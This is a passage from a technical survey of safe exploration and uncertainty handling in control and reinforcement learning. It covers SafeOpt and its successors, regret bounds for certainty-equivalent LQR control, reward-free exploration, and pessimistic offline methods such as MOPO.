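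An agent that only sought reward would never get there. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which tries the certified option with the highest upper bound. In this example, Safe-UCB never tries setting 3, because its upper bound of 2.8 is below the lower bound of setting 1. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, SafeOpt had lower regret on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck after failing to test low-scoring options at the edge of the safe set. To get past a pessimistic limit, an agent therefore needs a reason to collect data about safety as well as optimism about reward.

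The difference was smaller on real data. The two algorithms found options with nearly the same average score on movie ratings and on muscle responses recorded from rats with spinal injuries. Both rarely chose unsafe options, while an optimistic algorithm with no safety limit soon chose them.

SafeOpt guarantees that, with high probability, every trial is safe and, after enough trials, the algorithm identifies an option within ε of the best one it can safely reach. It recommends the option with the highest lower bound, so the final choice is still slightly pessimistic. This has little effect by then, because the upper and lower bounds on every serious candidate are at most ε apart.

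### Where expansion stalls

The guarantee covers only options that the agent can safely reach, and that set can be much smaller than the set of safe options. Suppose the safety margin at position x is 2 − 0.5x, so that the real boundary is at x = 4. The agent starts at x = 0 and knows that the margin changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. If its lower bound stays an amount ε below the truth, it can certify x′ from x when

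(2 − 0.5x) − ε − 0.5(x′ − x) ≥ 0, which simplifies to x′ ≤ 4 − 2ε.

Expansion stops at 3.6 when the remaining error is 0.2. When the error is 1, it stops at 2 and leaves out half of the safe region.

This is the pessimism trap again, but at the edge of the safe set. Inside the set, nothing discourages the agent from trying uncertain options. An agent stuck at x = 2 loses no reward if the reward is highest at x = 1, but it loses a great deal if the reward rises all the way to x = 4.

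More measurements can shift the boundary, but with diminishing returns. Error from noise falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of measurements, so cutting it from 1 to 0.2 takes about 25 times as many measurements. Some error may never go away, such as a constant sensor bias that the agent has to allow for.

An overcautious value of L does less harm here. If the agent assumes that the margin can change by 1 per unit instead of 0.5, and the error is 0.2, it certifies positions up to 1.8, then 2.7, then 3.15, and approaches the same limit of 3.6 over many steps instead of reaching it in one. Too low a value of L is worse because it can lead the agent to certify unsafe positions. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted SafeOpt to tune a flying robot's controller and avoided L by using the Gaussian process's predictions to decide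 what was safe. The guarantee then depends on a good choice of kernel.

If the safe region has a gap, no amount of data lets the agent certify options beyond it. Suppose the margin becomes positive again beyond x = 6, and the best option is at 7. To certify position 6 from x, the agent needs a margin at x of at least 0.5(6 − x), or 3 − 0.5x. The true margin is 2 − 0.5x, which is 1 too small. The same holds for any gap that the agent can't go around, because a safe point's margin can be no larger than L times its distance to the nearest unsafe point. That is too small to certify anything on the far side. An agent that stays within certified options therefore never learns whether there are better ones beyond the gap. *GoSafe* (2021) extended SafeOpt with the aim of finding the best controller overall, not just the best one connected to the starting point.

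### Expanding first, optimising second

SafeOpt switches between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best option. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which does these in two separate stages. StageOpt first tries only options that could enlarge the set, choosing the one with the widest safety bounds. It then looks for the highest reward inside the set, choosing the option with the highest sum of estimated reward and a multiple of the standard deviation.

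One reason for the split is that safety and reward may be unrelated quantities, such as a temperature and a gripping force. SafeOpt compares the widths of their bounds, which makes little sense in that case. In simulations, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good options sooner. It ended the first stage when the set had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 of the 100 trials. Such a rule saves time, but it can end the stage when a few more measurements would have enlarged the set.

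They also used a version of StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient, in 564 trials over ten weeks. The algorithm chose no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns did better than the physicians' best choice. The physicians judged that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, so exploring that region took more than half of the trials. It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the algorithm, because there was only one patient and the model assumed that the patient's responses did not change over the ten weeks.

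An agent that moves between states, such as a rover, can get stranded. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to such agents. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a state only if it can certify that the state is safe and that there are safe routes to it and back. SafeMDP explores the entire region it can safely reach and ignores reward.

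*Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) added reward but did not use two stages. Its agent computes two values for each move, one assuming that all uncertain states are safe and one assuming that they are all unsafe. It then takes the certified move with the highest weighted average of the two. Uncertainty about safety therefore affects both the limit and the objective, where it raises the value of moves toward places that might lead to valuable states.

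They tested this on two areas of Mars, where agents earned reward for time spent in a region of scientific interest. In the first, their agent collected a reward of 36, compared with 29 for Moldovan and Abbeel's method and 5 for SafeMDP. An agent told from the start which states were safe collected 48. In the second area, their agent collected 67, an agent given the safe states collected 78, and one also given the locations of the rewards collected 458, so missing safety information reduced the reward there far less than missing reward information did.

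Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, then adopted the two-stage approach. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first enlarges the safe set, then fixes it and maximises an optimistic estimate of reward within it. The second stage can therefore ignore uncertainty about safety. In a simulated 20 by 20 grid, SNO-MDP reached the optimal reward. Wachi and Sui report in a shorter version of the paper that the 2018 method sometimes got stuck because it hadn't enlarged the safe set enough. None of the methods took an unsafe action.

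### Measuring only what matters

One objection to two-stage methods is that an agent mapping the whole boundary of the safe region spends most of its effort on places irrelevant to its task. Each measurement takes time, costs money or burdens a patient. The problem is worse in two or more dimensions because the boundary contains many more points.

SNO-MDP partly addresses this with a test for ending the first stage early. The agent assumes that every uncertain state is safe and gives the highest reward the data allow, while every certified state gives the lowest. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the certified set, further expansion can't increase the reward. For example, the agent stops expanding if certified states offer at least 5 per step and uncertain ones at most 4, but continues if an uncertain state might offer 7. The test decides only whether to collect more safety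 data.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, went further and used the task to choose each measurement. Their algorithm, GoOSE, can be added to any ordinary learning algorithm that doesn't account for safety. The ordinary algorithm suggests an option from among those that the data have not ruled out. If GoOSE has certified the option, the agent tries it. Otherwise GoOSE looks for uncertain options that would help it reach the suggestion, such as points along a path towards it, and takes measurements at certified options that could show whether the uncertain ones are safe. It continues until it certifies the suggestion or finds that it can't at the accuracy ε. In the second case, it removes the option and the ordinary algorithm suggests another.

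Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP and with Wachi and colleagues' 2018 method on 64 simulated rover trips across 16 areas of Mars. Each rover had to find a safe path to a given goal. The table gives each result as a percentage of SafeMDP's.

| | GoOSE | Wachi and colleagues' 2018 method |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
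| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed less than a third as many measurements as SafeMDP, which answers much of the objection. In 800 artificial worlds, SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many as GoOSE. GoOSE needed only modestly fewer measurements than the 2018 method, and its exploration cost was about 18 times as high. Turchetta and colleagues expected this because GoOSE chose measurements for their information and not for the length of the drive. They suggest giving lower priority to distant places where driving is expensive. The 2018 method is not guaranteed to find a safe path when one exists.

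In the worst case, GoOSE may still have to explore everything that SafeMDP would. It also has the same limits on expansion. In the example above, it too would stop at 3.6, and it would never cross the gap. The proof of safety doesn't strictly apply to the experiments, because they used narrower bounds than it requires and certified options from those bounds without using L.

Of the algorithms of this period, GoOSE comes closest to separating model uncertainty from the control objective while enforcing a safety constraint. It leaves the task algorithm's objective unchanged, applies a pessimistic safety limit, and uses uncertainty about safety to choose which measurements to take.

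### The freezing robot

All these algorithms assume that the agent has at least one safe option it can learn from. A robot in a crowd may have only one, standing still, and may learn little from it. Suppose a robot meets a pedestrian in a corridor 4 metres wide. It predicts the pedestrian's position across the corridor with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres after one second and 1 metre after two, and it avoids anywhere within two standard deviations of the predicted position. The forbidden band is 2 metres wide after one second. After two seconds it is 4 metres wide and fills the corridor, so the robot rejects every plan to pass and stops. If another pedestrian is approaching a second later, the robot repeats the calculation.

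Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot either stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Growing uncertainty causes the problem in the corridor, but Trautman and Krause concluded that predictive uncertainty has "little to do with" it in crowds. Even if the robot predicts each person's path exactly, a dense crowd may leave no gap for it. People get through because they make room for one another, and a planner that predicts each person separately leaves this out. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this cooperation, and develops a prediction method that includes it.

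A robot that freezes for this reason has a wrong model, and neither a looser safety limit nor better forecasts of each pedestrian would correct it. Evidence of how people respond to a moving robot would help, but the robot can't collect it while standing still.

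## Proofs about planning as if the model were correct, 2018 to 2024

The self-tuning regulators of the 1970s chose control inputs as if their estimates were correct, and engineers added a test signal when normal operation provided too little data. Starting in 2018, several groups worked out how much reward this approach loses over a given number of steps. Their results are the strongest theoretical support for keeping uncertainty out of the control objective, but they depend on conditions that many risky tasks don't meet.

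Most of the proofs concern the linear quadratic regulator. The state x and the input u are lists of numbers, and the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where w is random noise. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. The designer knows Q and R but not A, which describes how the state evolves without input, or B, which describes how the state responds to inputs. If the designer knew both A and B, a standard equation would give the best controller, which has the form u = Kx. A certainty-equivalent controller puts estimates of A and B into the same equation. Its regret is its total cost over T steps minus T times the best controller's average cost per step.

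### Why one rate is slower than the other

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, designed a controller that allows for errors in its model. It works in epochs, each twice as long as the last. In each epoch it runs its current policy with random noise added to the inputs, then re-estimates A and B, computes a bound ε on the error, and looks for a policy that will do well on every system within ε of the estimate. In this calculation, a number γ limits how strongly the policy can amplify model errors. Keeping γ below 1 guarantees that the true system is stable, meaning that deviations die out. The square root of the predicted cost is also multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.2 raises it by 25 per cent. Uncertainty therefore affects both the safety limit and the objective. With high probability, the regret is at most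 of order T^(2/3). This rate and those below ignore logarithmic factors.

In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied the controller that treats the estimated model as correct. They proved that if the model error ε is small enough, this controller's extra cost per step, compared with the optimal controller, is at most a constant times ε². The bound for the robust controller, which allows for model error, was a constant times ε.

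The square arises because the loss curve is smooth and flat at its minimum. A small error in the model causes a proportionally small error in the controller, which raises the loss by only about the square of that error. In the earlier problem with one unknown gain, the target and the true gain are both 1. With an estimate of m, the certainty-equivalent input is 1/m and the loss is (1/m − 1)². An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.012, and an estimate of 0.99 gives 0.0001. An estimate of 0.1 makes the input ten times too large and gives a loss of 81, which is the violent behaviour that cautious control was meant to prevent.

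This difference determines how much noise is worth adding. Suppose the controller adds noise of variance s for T steps. Leaving out constants, the noise costs sT in total and reduces the squared model error to about 1/(sT). If the loss per step is proportional to the squared error, the model error costs T × 1/(sT) = 1/s in total, so

regret ≈ sT + 1/s.

The two terms are equal when s = T^(−1/2), and the regret is then 2T^(1/2). If the loss per step is proportional to the error itself, the model error costs T × 1/√(sT) = √(T/s), so

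regret ≈ sT + √(T/s).

These terms are equal when s = T^(−1/3), which gives 2T^(2/3). Over a million steps, the first formula gives a regret of 2,000 and the second gives 20,000. These totals assume the controller has its final model from the start, but re-estimating the model in epochs of doubling length changes them only by a constant factor. Mania and colleagues used this argument to show that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves regret of order T^(1/2), a rate they credit to earlier work by Faradonbeh and others.

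The comparison doesn't prove that pessimism makes regret grow faster. Dean and colleagues showed that their algorithm's regret is at least of order T^(2/3), but this follows from the amount of noise it adds, which they chose to balance a loss bound proportional to ε. If a robust controller's actual loss falls with ε², it can use less noise and also achieve regret of order T^(1/2). The old cautious rule's loss does fall with ε². In the one-gain problem, suppose the estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, which gives it a variance of 0.01. The cautious rule then loses 0.0096 on average, and certainty equivalence loses 0.0103.

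The simulations by Dean and colleagues also show little difference between the methods. In 500 trials on a slightly unstable system with three state variables, their robust method, certainty equivalence with the same noise schedule, an optimistic method and a randomised one all had similar regret. The robust method did have an advantage if learning stopped early, because its controller at that point would perform better than the others if run indefinitely.

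A third design comes closer to the separation position. Mania and colleagues discuss earlier work in which Dean and others tested two robust methods, one that guaranteed only stability and one that also guaranteed performance. The stability-only method did better when the model error was small. Mania and colleagues explain that the stability constraint then no longer excludes the certainty-equivalent controller, so the method returns it. Pessimism in the constraint thus protected against a poor model without reducing performance once the model was good.

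### What random noise can and cannot find

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proved that for any algorithm and almost any linear system, there is a similar system on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order √(d_u² d_x T), where d_u is the number of inputs and d_x the number of state variables. It also proved that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this rate. The lower bound rules out regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, which some researchers had hoped for.

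The lower bound comes from the difficulty in Åström's example, where data collected under one fixed control rule fitted two different models. If a controller always applies u = Kx, the next state is (A + BK)x + w, and the data determine only the sum A + BK. For any matrix Δ of the right size, the system with A − ΔK and B + Δ produces exactly the same data. This second system has a different best controller, so the agent has to depart from u = Kx to find out which system it has. If its squared departures add up to D, they add about D to the loss and leave a squared model error of about 1/D, which adds another T/D over the whole run. The total, D + T/D, is at least 2√T however the agent chooses its departures.

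A + BK can be estimated from the system's response to the noise w alone, so only the remaining d_x × d_u unknown numbers need deliberate exploration. The number of inputs therefore matters more than the number of state variables. With 100 state variables and 2 inputs, the new bound is proportional to 20√T, and the bound by Mania and colleagues to about 1,030√T.

Optimism also achieves regret of order T^(1/2). An optimistic controller plans for the most favourable system consistent with its data, so its objective includes model uncertainty. The early version required solving an optimisation problem for which no efficient method was known, and later work found an efficient substitute with a larger regret bound. On linear systems, the main advantages of separation over optimism are therefore that it is simpler and scales better to systems with many state variables.

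Random noise works on these systems because they respond in proportion to every small push. Simchowitz and Foster note that in general reinforcement learning, such noise can need exponentially many trials. For example, if an agent reaches a reward only by choosing the correct one of two actions 20 times in a row, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. Tasks like this need a deliberate way of choosing which data to collect.

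### Experiments chosen for the task

In *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) specified precisely how uncertainty should guide data collection but did not use it to choose the final controller. Their agent first experiments for T steps, with a limit on the average size of its inputs. It then proposes a controller and is judged only on how well that controller performs.

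Some model errors matter more to the task than others. The method measures this with a matrix H, the model-task Hessian, which gives the rate at which the final cost rises with the squared error in each direction. A second matrix, Γ, records how strongly the experiments excite the system in each direction. The expected loss is then proportional to

tr(HΓ⁻¹)/T,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The agent should choose inputs that make this as small as possible.

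Suppose a model has two unknown numbers, and an error in the first adds 100 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the second. Each experiment measures one of them, and n measurements of a number give a squared error of 1/n. An agent that minimised its total uncertainty would divide 110 experiments equally, for a loss of 100/55 + 1/55, or about 1.84. If it instead used 100 on the first number and 10 on the second, its loss would be 100/100 + 1/10 = 1.1.

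H and Γ depend on the true system, which the agent doesn't know. Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm, TOPLE, therefore starts with random inputs and uses the results to estimate the system. It then chooses the inputs that would be best if the estimate were right, updates the estimate, repeats this in epochs of doubling length, and finally returns the certainty-equivalent controller. They proved that, for smooth costs and stable systems, no method can beat TOPLE by more than a constant or logarithmic factor once T is large. In one of their examples, experiments chosen without regard to the task led to a loss larger than TOPLE's by at least a factor of the number of state variables.

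They also separated the choice of experiments from the use of the data. With enough data, collected in any reasonable way, certainty equivalence makes nearly the best possible use of the data. This is the most direct theoretical support for premise 4 of the separation argument, that a policy based on the best estimate does well once the data are good. The result applies to an average over random data from similar systems and does not limit the damage in a single bad run.

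Another of their theorems shows that trying to perform well while learning limits how good an agent's final controller can be. If the agent's regret over T steps is at most R, its final controller must have an excess cost per step of at least order 1/R. An algorithm with the best possible regret, of order √T, therefore ends with an excess cost of at least order 1/√T, while dedicated experiments achieve 1/T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, these are 0.001 and 0.000001. This happens because a good controller soon settles near u = Kx and stops producing the data that would improve it.

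A separate experimental phase does not always lower the total cost. If experimenting costs 1 per step, a phase of 1,000 steps costs 1,000. If it leaves an excess cost of 0.001 per step and the controller then runs for a million steps, that adds another 1,000. The total of 2,000 is the same as for certainty equivalence with continual noise. A separate phase is most useful when experimenting adds little cost, as in a laboratory, or when the final controller will run for a very long time.

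Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, extended this approach to systems that respond nonlinearly. Earlier guarantees of this kind required the model to be linear in its unknown parameters. Their algorithm, ALCOI, spends part of its budget on an initial exploration policy and makes a rough estimate. It uses the estimate to find the experiments most informative about the task, runs a mixture of these and the initial policy, and fits the model again. It then returns the certainty-equivalent controller. After enough exploration, the excess cost is at most

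(difficulty of control × difficulty of identification) / number of exploration runs.

The example used to illustrate ALCOI is a point that moves on a plane with four hidden obstacles, each of which pushes the point away when it comes near. The obstacles are 5 units from the centre in the four compass directions, and the task is to hold the point 5.5 units to the right, so only the obstacle on the right matters. Random inputs rarely bring the point close enough to any obstacle to locate it. A method that tries to reduce all uncertainty visits all four, while ALCOI explores mostly near the one on the right. Over 100 runs, ALCOI's average excess cost was lower than that of both alternatives at every stage.

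### Exploring before the reward is known

TOPLE and ALCOI save effort because they are given the task in advance. Designers often change a reward function after seeing the behaviour it produces, and data collected for the first version may not suit the second. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data an agent would need to plan well for any reward it might later receive. The agent first collects data without a reward, then receives a reward function and must find a good policy without collecting more data.

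Their method has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. It collects data by running policies drawn at random from this collection.
3. It estimates the probability of each transition from how often it occurred.
4. For any reward function supplied later, it plans as if these estimates were right.

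The invented rewards solve the problem of needing 20 correct actions in a row, because they train the agent to reach each state along the way. The final plan contains no penalty or bonus for uncertainty. This method separates learning from control more completely than any other in this period, because the agent gathers its data before it has an objective.

The separation increases the amount of data needed. For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and an error of at most ε in the final policy's value, the method needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes when ε is small. Jin and colleagues proved that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε², whereas an agent that knows its reward needs about H²SA/ε². Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the requirement by at least about S. With 100 states, exploring once for all tasks would take less data than learning each separately only with roughly 100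 or more tasks.

Later algorithms use uncertainty directly to guide exploration in the first phase. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) chooses which data to collect so as to reduce the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes states by a list of features, which suits problems with too many states to count. It gives the exploring agent a reward based on how uncertain its predictions are. Its planner then adds a similar uncertainty bonus to any reward it is given, so uncertainty stays in the control objective.

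Reward-free exploration ignores states that are very hard to reach, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes can hardly affect a policy's average reward. With 100 states, 10 steps per episode and a permitted error of 0.1, the method can ignore any state that no policy reaches with a probability above 5 in a million. This is sensible for ordinary rewards but not for disasters. If such a state carried a loss of one million, as a fallen pole did in Schneider's experiment, its expected loss could be as high as 5, half the largest total reward an episode can give.

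### When the conditions fail

The guarantees for certainty equivalence hold only once the model is fairly accurate. Suppose an input u changes a deviation x to 1.2x + u, and the objective barely penalizes inputs. The best controller applies u = −1.2x, which removes the deviation in one step. A controller that estimates the input's gain as 0.5 instead of 1 applies −2.4x, which leaves a deviation of −1.2x. The deviation then changes direction and grows by 20 per cent at every step, reaching 38 times its original size after 20 steps. Data from such large movements would soon correct the estimate, but a real machine might break before that happened.

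Mania and colleagues acknowledge that certainty equivalence needs a much smaller initial error than the robust controller, and conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. The bound by Simchowitz and Foster, for example, requires an error below 1/(54p⁵), where p is at least 1 and measures how hard the system is to control even with perfect knowledge. For p = 2, the limit is about 0.0006. The proof needs this condition, but certainty equivalence may still work when the error is larger. In the simulations by Dean and colleagues, 100 steps of initial data were enough for it to perform about as well as the other methods.

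Those 100 steps came from a controller that already kept the system stable, and both regret guarantees assume that the agent starts with one. This controller has the same role as the initial safe options in SafeOpt. Dean and colleagues consider the assumption mild, because designers can find such a controller in advance or, in practice, begin with random inputs. Neither option helps much with a helicopter that would crash under random inputs and has no reliable simulator. Wagenmaker and colleagues avoid the problem in their main results by assuming that the system is stable without any control.

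Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm keeps using the starting controller until its confidence bounds show that the new one will be reliable. It therefore uses uncertainty to decide when to switch controllers, but not to change the cost it minimises. Even the best-known proof in favour of naive exploration is closer to separation with a safety constraint than to full separation.

Smoothness is just as important, because the squared-error argument requires a rounded minimum. Suppose a cutting tool works faster the harder a machine presses it, until it snaps. The best force is just below the breaking point. A controller that aims for the estimated breaking point will exceed the real one about half the time, and a more accurate estimate makes it overshoot by less, but not less often. Staying ε below the estimate avoids most breakages but loses speed in proportion to ε, which by the earlier arithmetic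 leads to regret of order T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2). The safety margin is worth the lost speed, but the T^(1/2) rate no longer follows from the proof.

Exploration can also break a safety limit. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so if its standard deviation is 0.1 and a push of more than 0.4 in either direction is dangerous, it will produce about 63 dangerous pushes in a million steps. Dean and colleagues added limits on the state in a simulation based on a server farm with unpredictable demand. The limits greatly reduced the largest deviations over 500 trials, but the researchers left the general problems of safety constraints and nonlinear systems open. ALCOI later dealt with smooth nonlinear systems, though it has no safety constraint and doesn't count performance during exploration. After 2020, other researchers added safety limits to reward-free exploration.

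Some of the technical conditions have become weaker. For their explicit bound, Mania and colleagues assumed that inputs could steer the system from any state to any other, while Simchowitz and Foster needed only that some controller could stabilise it. Steier reports in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that many guarantees for more flexible models still depend on Bellman completeness, which requires, roughly, that the model class can represent the result of every planning step. Designers can rarely verify this condition, but Steier suggests testing it partially by fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether their errors on new data grow with the planning horizon. If they do, the model class is probably too simple for the guarantee to apply.

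All of these methods also need to choose their own data. Steier describes reward-free exploration as collecting coverage, meaning data on the states that matter, in advance, whereas an agent with a fixed dataset is limited to the coverage that dataset provides.

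## Penalising uncertainty when no new data can be gathered, 2020 to 2026

A hospital may want to learn a treatment policy from old patient records without trying unusual doses on anyone. In offline learning like this, the designer must choose a policy before seeing how it performs, so they can't discover a wrong estimate by acting until training is over. The argument for putting uncertainty in the control objective is therefore strongest in offline learning.

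### Picking the luckiest error

The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose an agent measures the value of ten actions once each, with noise of standard deviation 1, and every action is worth 0. If the agent picks the action with the highest measurement, it will expect about 1.5 on average but get 0.

All ten actions are equally good here, so the agent's choice does no harm, although its forecast is inaccurate. A penalty for uncertainty wouldn't change the choice, because all ten are equally uncertain. The agent can choose badly when some actions have more data than others. Suppose one action is worth 1 and has been measured 100 times, while the other nine are worth 0 and have been measured once each. An agent that picks the highest average finds the good action about 21 per cent of the time. If it first subtracts two standard deviations from each average, it finds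 the good action about 98 per cent of the time.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a more extreme example with 1,000 actions. The first gives a reward 99 per cent of the time, and the dataset records 10,000 tries of it. The others each give a reward 1 per cent of the time and were tried once. At least one of those 999 tries almost certainly gave a reward, so that action has a 100 per cent success rate in the data, and the agent nearly always picks a bad action. Another million tries of the good action wouldn't change this.

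Model exploitation is the same effect, but with policies instead of actions. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are about 10³⁰ policies, and no dataset is enough to estimate the value of more than a few accurately. Buckman and colleagues argue that good policies are rare in most real tasks, so a policy chosen because its value was overestimated is probably a bad one.

### A penalised reward

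Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, put the correction into the reward. Their agent fits a model to the dataset and then trains a policy inside the model on

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ is a weight. They justify the penalty by noting that offline, the model's mistakes "will not be corrected with additional data collection".

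The formula comes from a lower bound on the true return. An error in predicting the next state can change the predicted return by at most the size of the error times the most that the next state could affect later reward. If u is an upper bound on the error, subtracting this amount at every step gives a total no higher than the policy's true return. The policy with the highest penalised return then falls short of any other policy by at most twice that other policy's total penalty. The policy that produced the data has a small penalty, so the new policy should do at least about as well.

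The theoretical weight, λ, is very large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of just 0.01 in the predicted probabilities cancels almost all of the highest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues set λ by hand. For u they used the largest standard deviation predicted by any model in an ensemble, which is not guaranteed to be an upper bound and also includes the environment's randomness.

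The tests used 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. The penalised agent beat the same agent without a penalty on 11 datasets, and averaged 37 against 24 across all 12. On the remaining dataset, which mixed expert and weaker data from a hopping robot, it scored 24 against 56 without the penalty, while copying the actions in the data scored 112. The penalised agent could still learn behaviour that the data did not show. In another test, it had to make a four-legged robot run at an angle using data from the robot running straight ahead. It scored 2,531, more than the best run in the data (2,312), while the unpenalised agent scored 14.

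### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, applied the penalty to value iteration, which works backwards from the last step and scores each action by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. With H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, their score for action a in state s at step h is

Q(s, a) = min{B(s, a) − Γ(s, a), H − h + 1}, or 0 if that is negative.

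B is the usual estimate, Γ is a bound on its error, and H − h + 1 is the maximum total reward from the remaining steps. Suppose that at the last step a familiar action has an estimate of 0.6 with an error of at most 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 0.9 with an error of at most 0.6. Subtracting the error bounds gives scores of 0.5 and 0.3, so the agent plans on the familiar action and values the state at 0.5. An earlier action that leads there, with an estimated reward of 0.4 and an error bound of 0.1, scores 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 without penalties.

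If the bounds hold, the resulting policy loses at most twice the sum of Γ along the path the best policy would take. Γ on other paths doesn't affect this limit, so the dataset needs to cover only what the best policy does. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they also proved that no method can guarantee a much smaller loss in the worst case.

Reversing the sign of Γ gives a standard exploration bonus for online learning, where an agent that overestimates an option tries it and discovers the error. An offline agent discovers an overestimate only after deployment, if at all. If it underestimates an option, it loses at most the chance to use that option.

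### What pessimism costs

Buckman and colleagues put this asymmetry into a bound. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, g(x) its estimated value and x\* the best option. An agent that picks the highest estimate loses at most

minₓ {[f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)]} + maxₓ {g(x) − f(x)}.

The first part is small if there is at least one good option that the agent doesn't greatly underestimate, but the second is small only if the agent doesn't greatly overestimate any option.

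Pessimism shrinks the second part and enlarges the first. Let μ(π) be the largest plausible error in the estimated value of policy π, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of the uncertainty that the agent subtracts. The bound becomes

min {shortfall of π + (1 + α)μ(π)} + (1 − α) max μ(π),

where the minimum and maximum run over all policies. Suppose the best policy has an error of up to 10, a mediocre one is worth 4 less but has an error of at most 0.5, and the least understood policy has an error of up to 20. With α = 0 the bound is 4.5 + 20 = 24.5. With α = 1 it is 5, and the agent may well end up with the mediocre policy. The underestimation has cost it 4, but it has avoided a possible loss several times as large.

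This bound is always lowest at α = 1, because no policy's uncertainty exceeds the maximum over all policies. Buckman and colleagues say that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1, which is consistent with the bound because the bound describes the worst case and actual errors are usually smaller. Finding the best α would mean trying policies in the real environment, which the offline setting forbids. A uniform penalty does not help, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves their order unchanged.

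In experiments on small video games, an agent with no penalty did well when trained on varied data and badly when trained on data from a near-optimal player. A pessimistic agent that stayed close to the recorded behaviour did better overall across the two kinds of data. In Freeway, however, the pessimistic agent barely improved on imitation, while the agent with no penalty played almost perfectly after training on moderately varied data.

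### Correcting for luck without a penalty

A better estimate can also correct a lucky maximum. In the example with one good action and nine worthless ones, suppose the agent assumes beforehand that values are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then halves each estimate based on a single measurement and hardly changes the one based on 100. The agent picks the good action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for raw averages, without any aversion to uncertainty. This approach depends on a reasonable prior, which is hard to supply for a complicated model.

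*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* develops this alternative. Its simplest test has two slot-machine arms and a dataset that covers only one, which pays half the time. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always chooses the known arm. A Bayesian agent trained on many plausible worlds learns to try the unknown arm briefly when deployed, then keep whichever is better. The Bayesian agent loses a little if the unknown arm is worse and gains much more if that arm is better.

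The full algorithm, NEUBAY, replaces the penalty with long imagined trajectories, typically of 64 to 512 steps. Long trajectories reduce overestimation, much of which comes from the learned value that the agent adds at the end of a trajectory. With a discount factor of 0.99, that value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.05 after 300. NEUBAY uses model uncertainty to decide when to end a trajectory, so uncertainty affects the training data but not the reward. Across 33 datasets, it roughly matched the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on 7. It did best on low-quality data, where the recorded behaviour leaves the most room for improvement.

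### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Uncertainty penalties remain standard in model-based offline learning. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives r − λu as the generic reward, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a version of MOPO to train policies for real robots. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the dataset includes it, as happened with the hopping robot.

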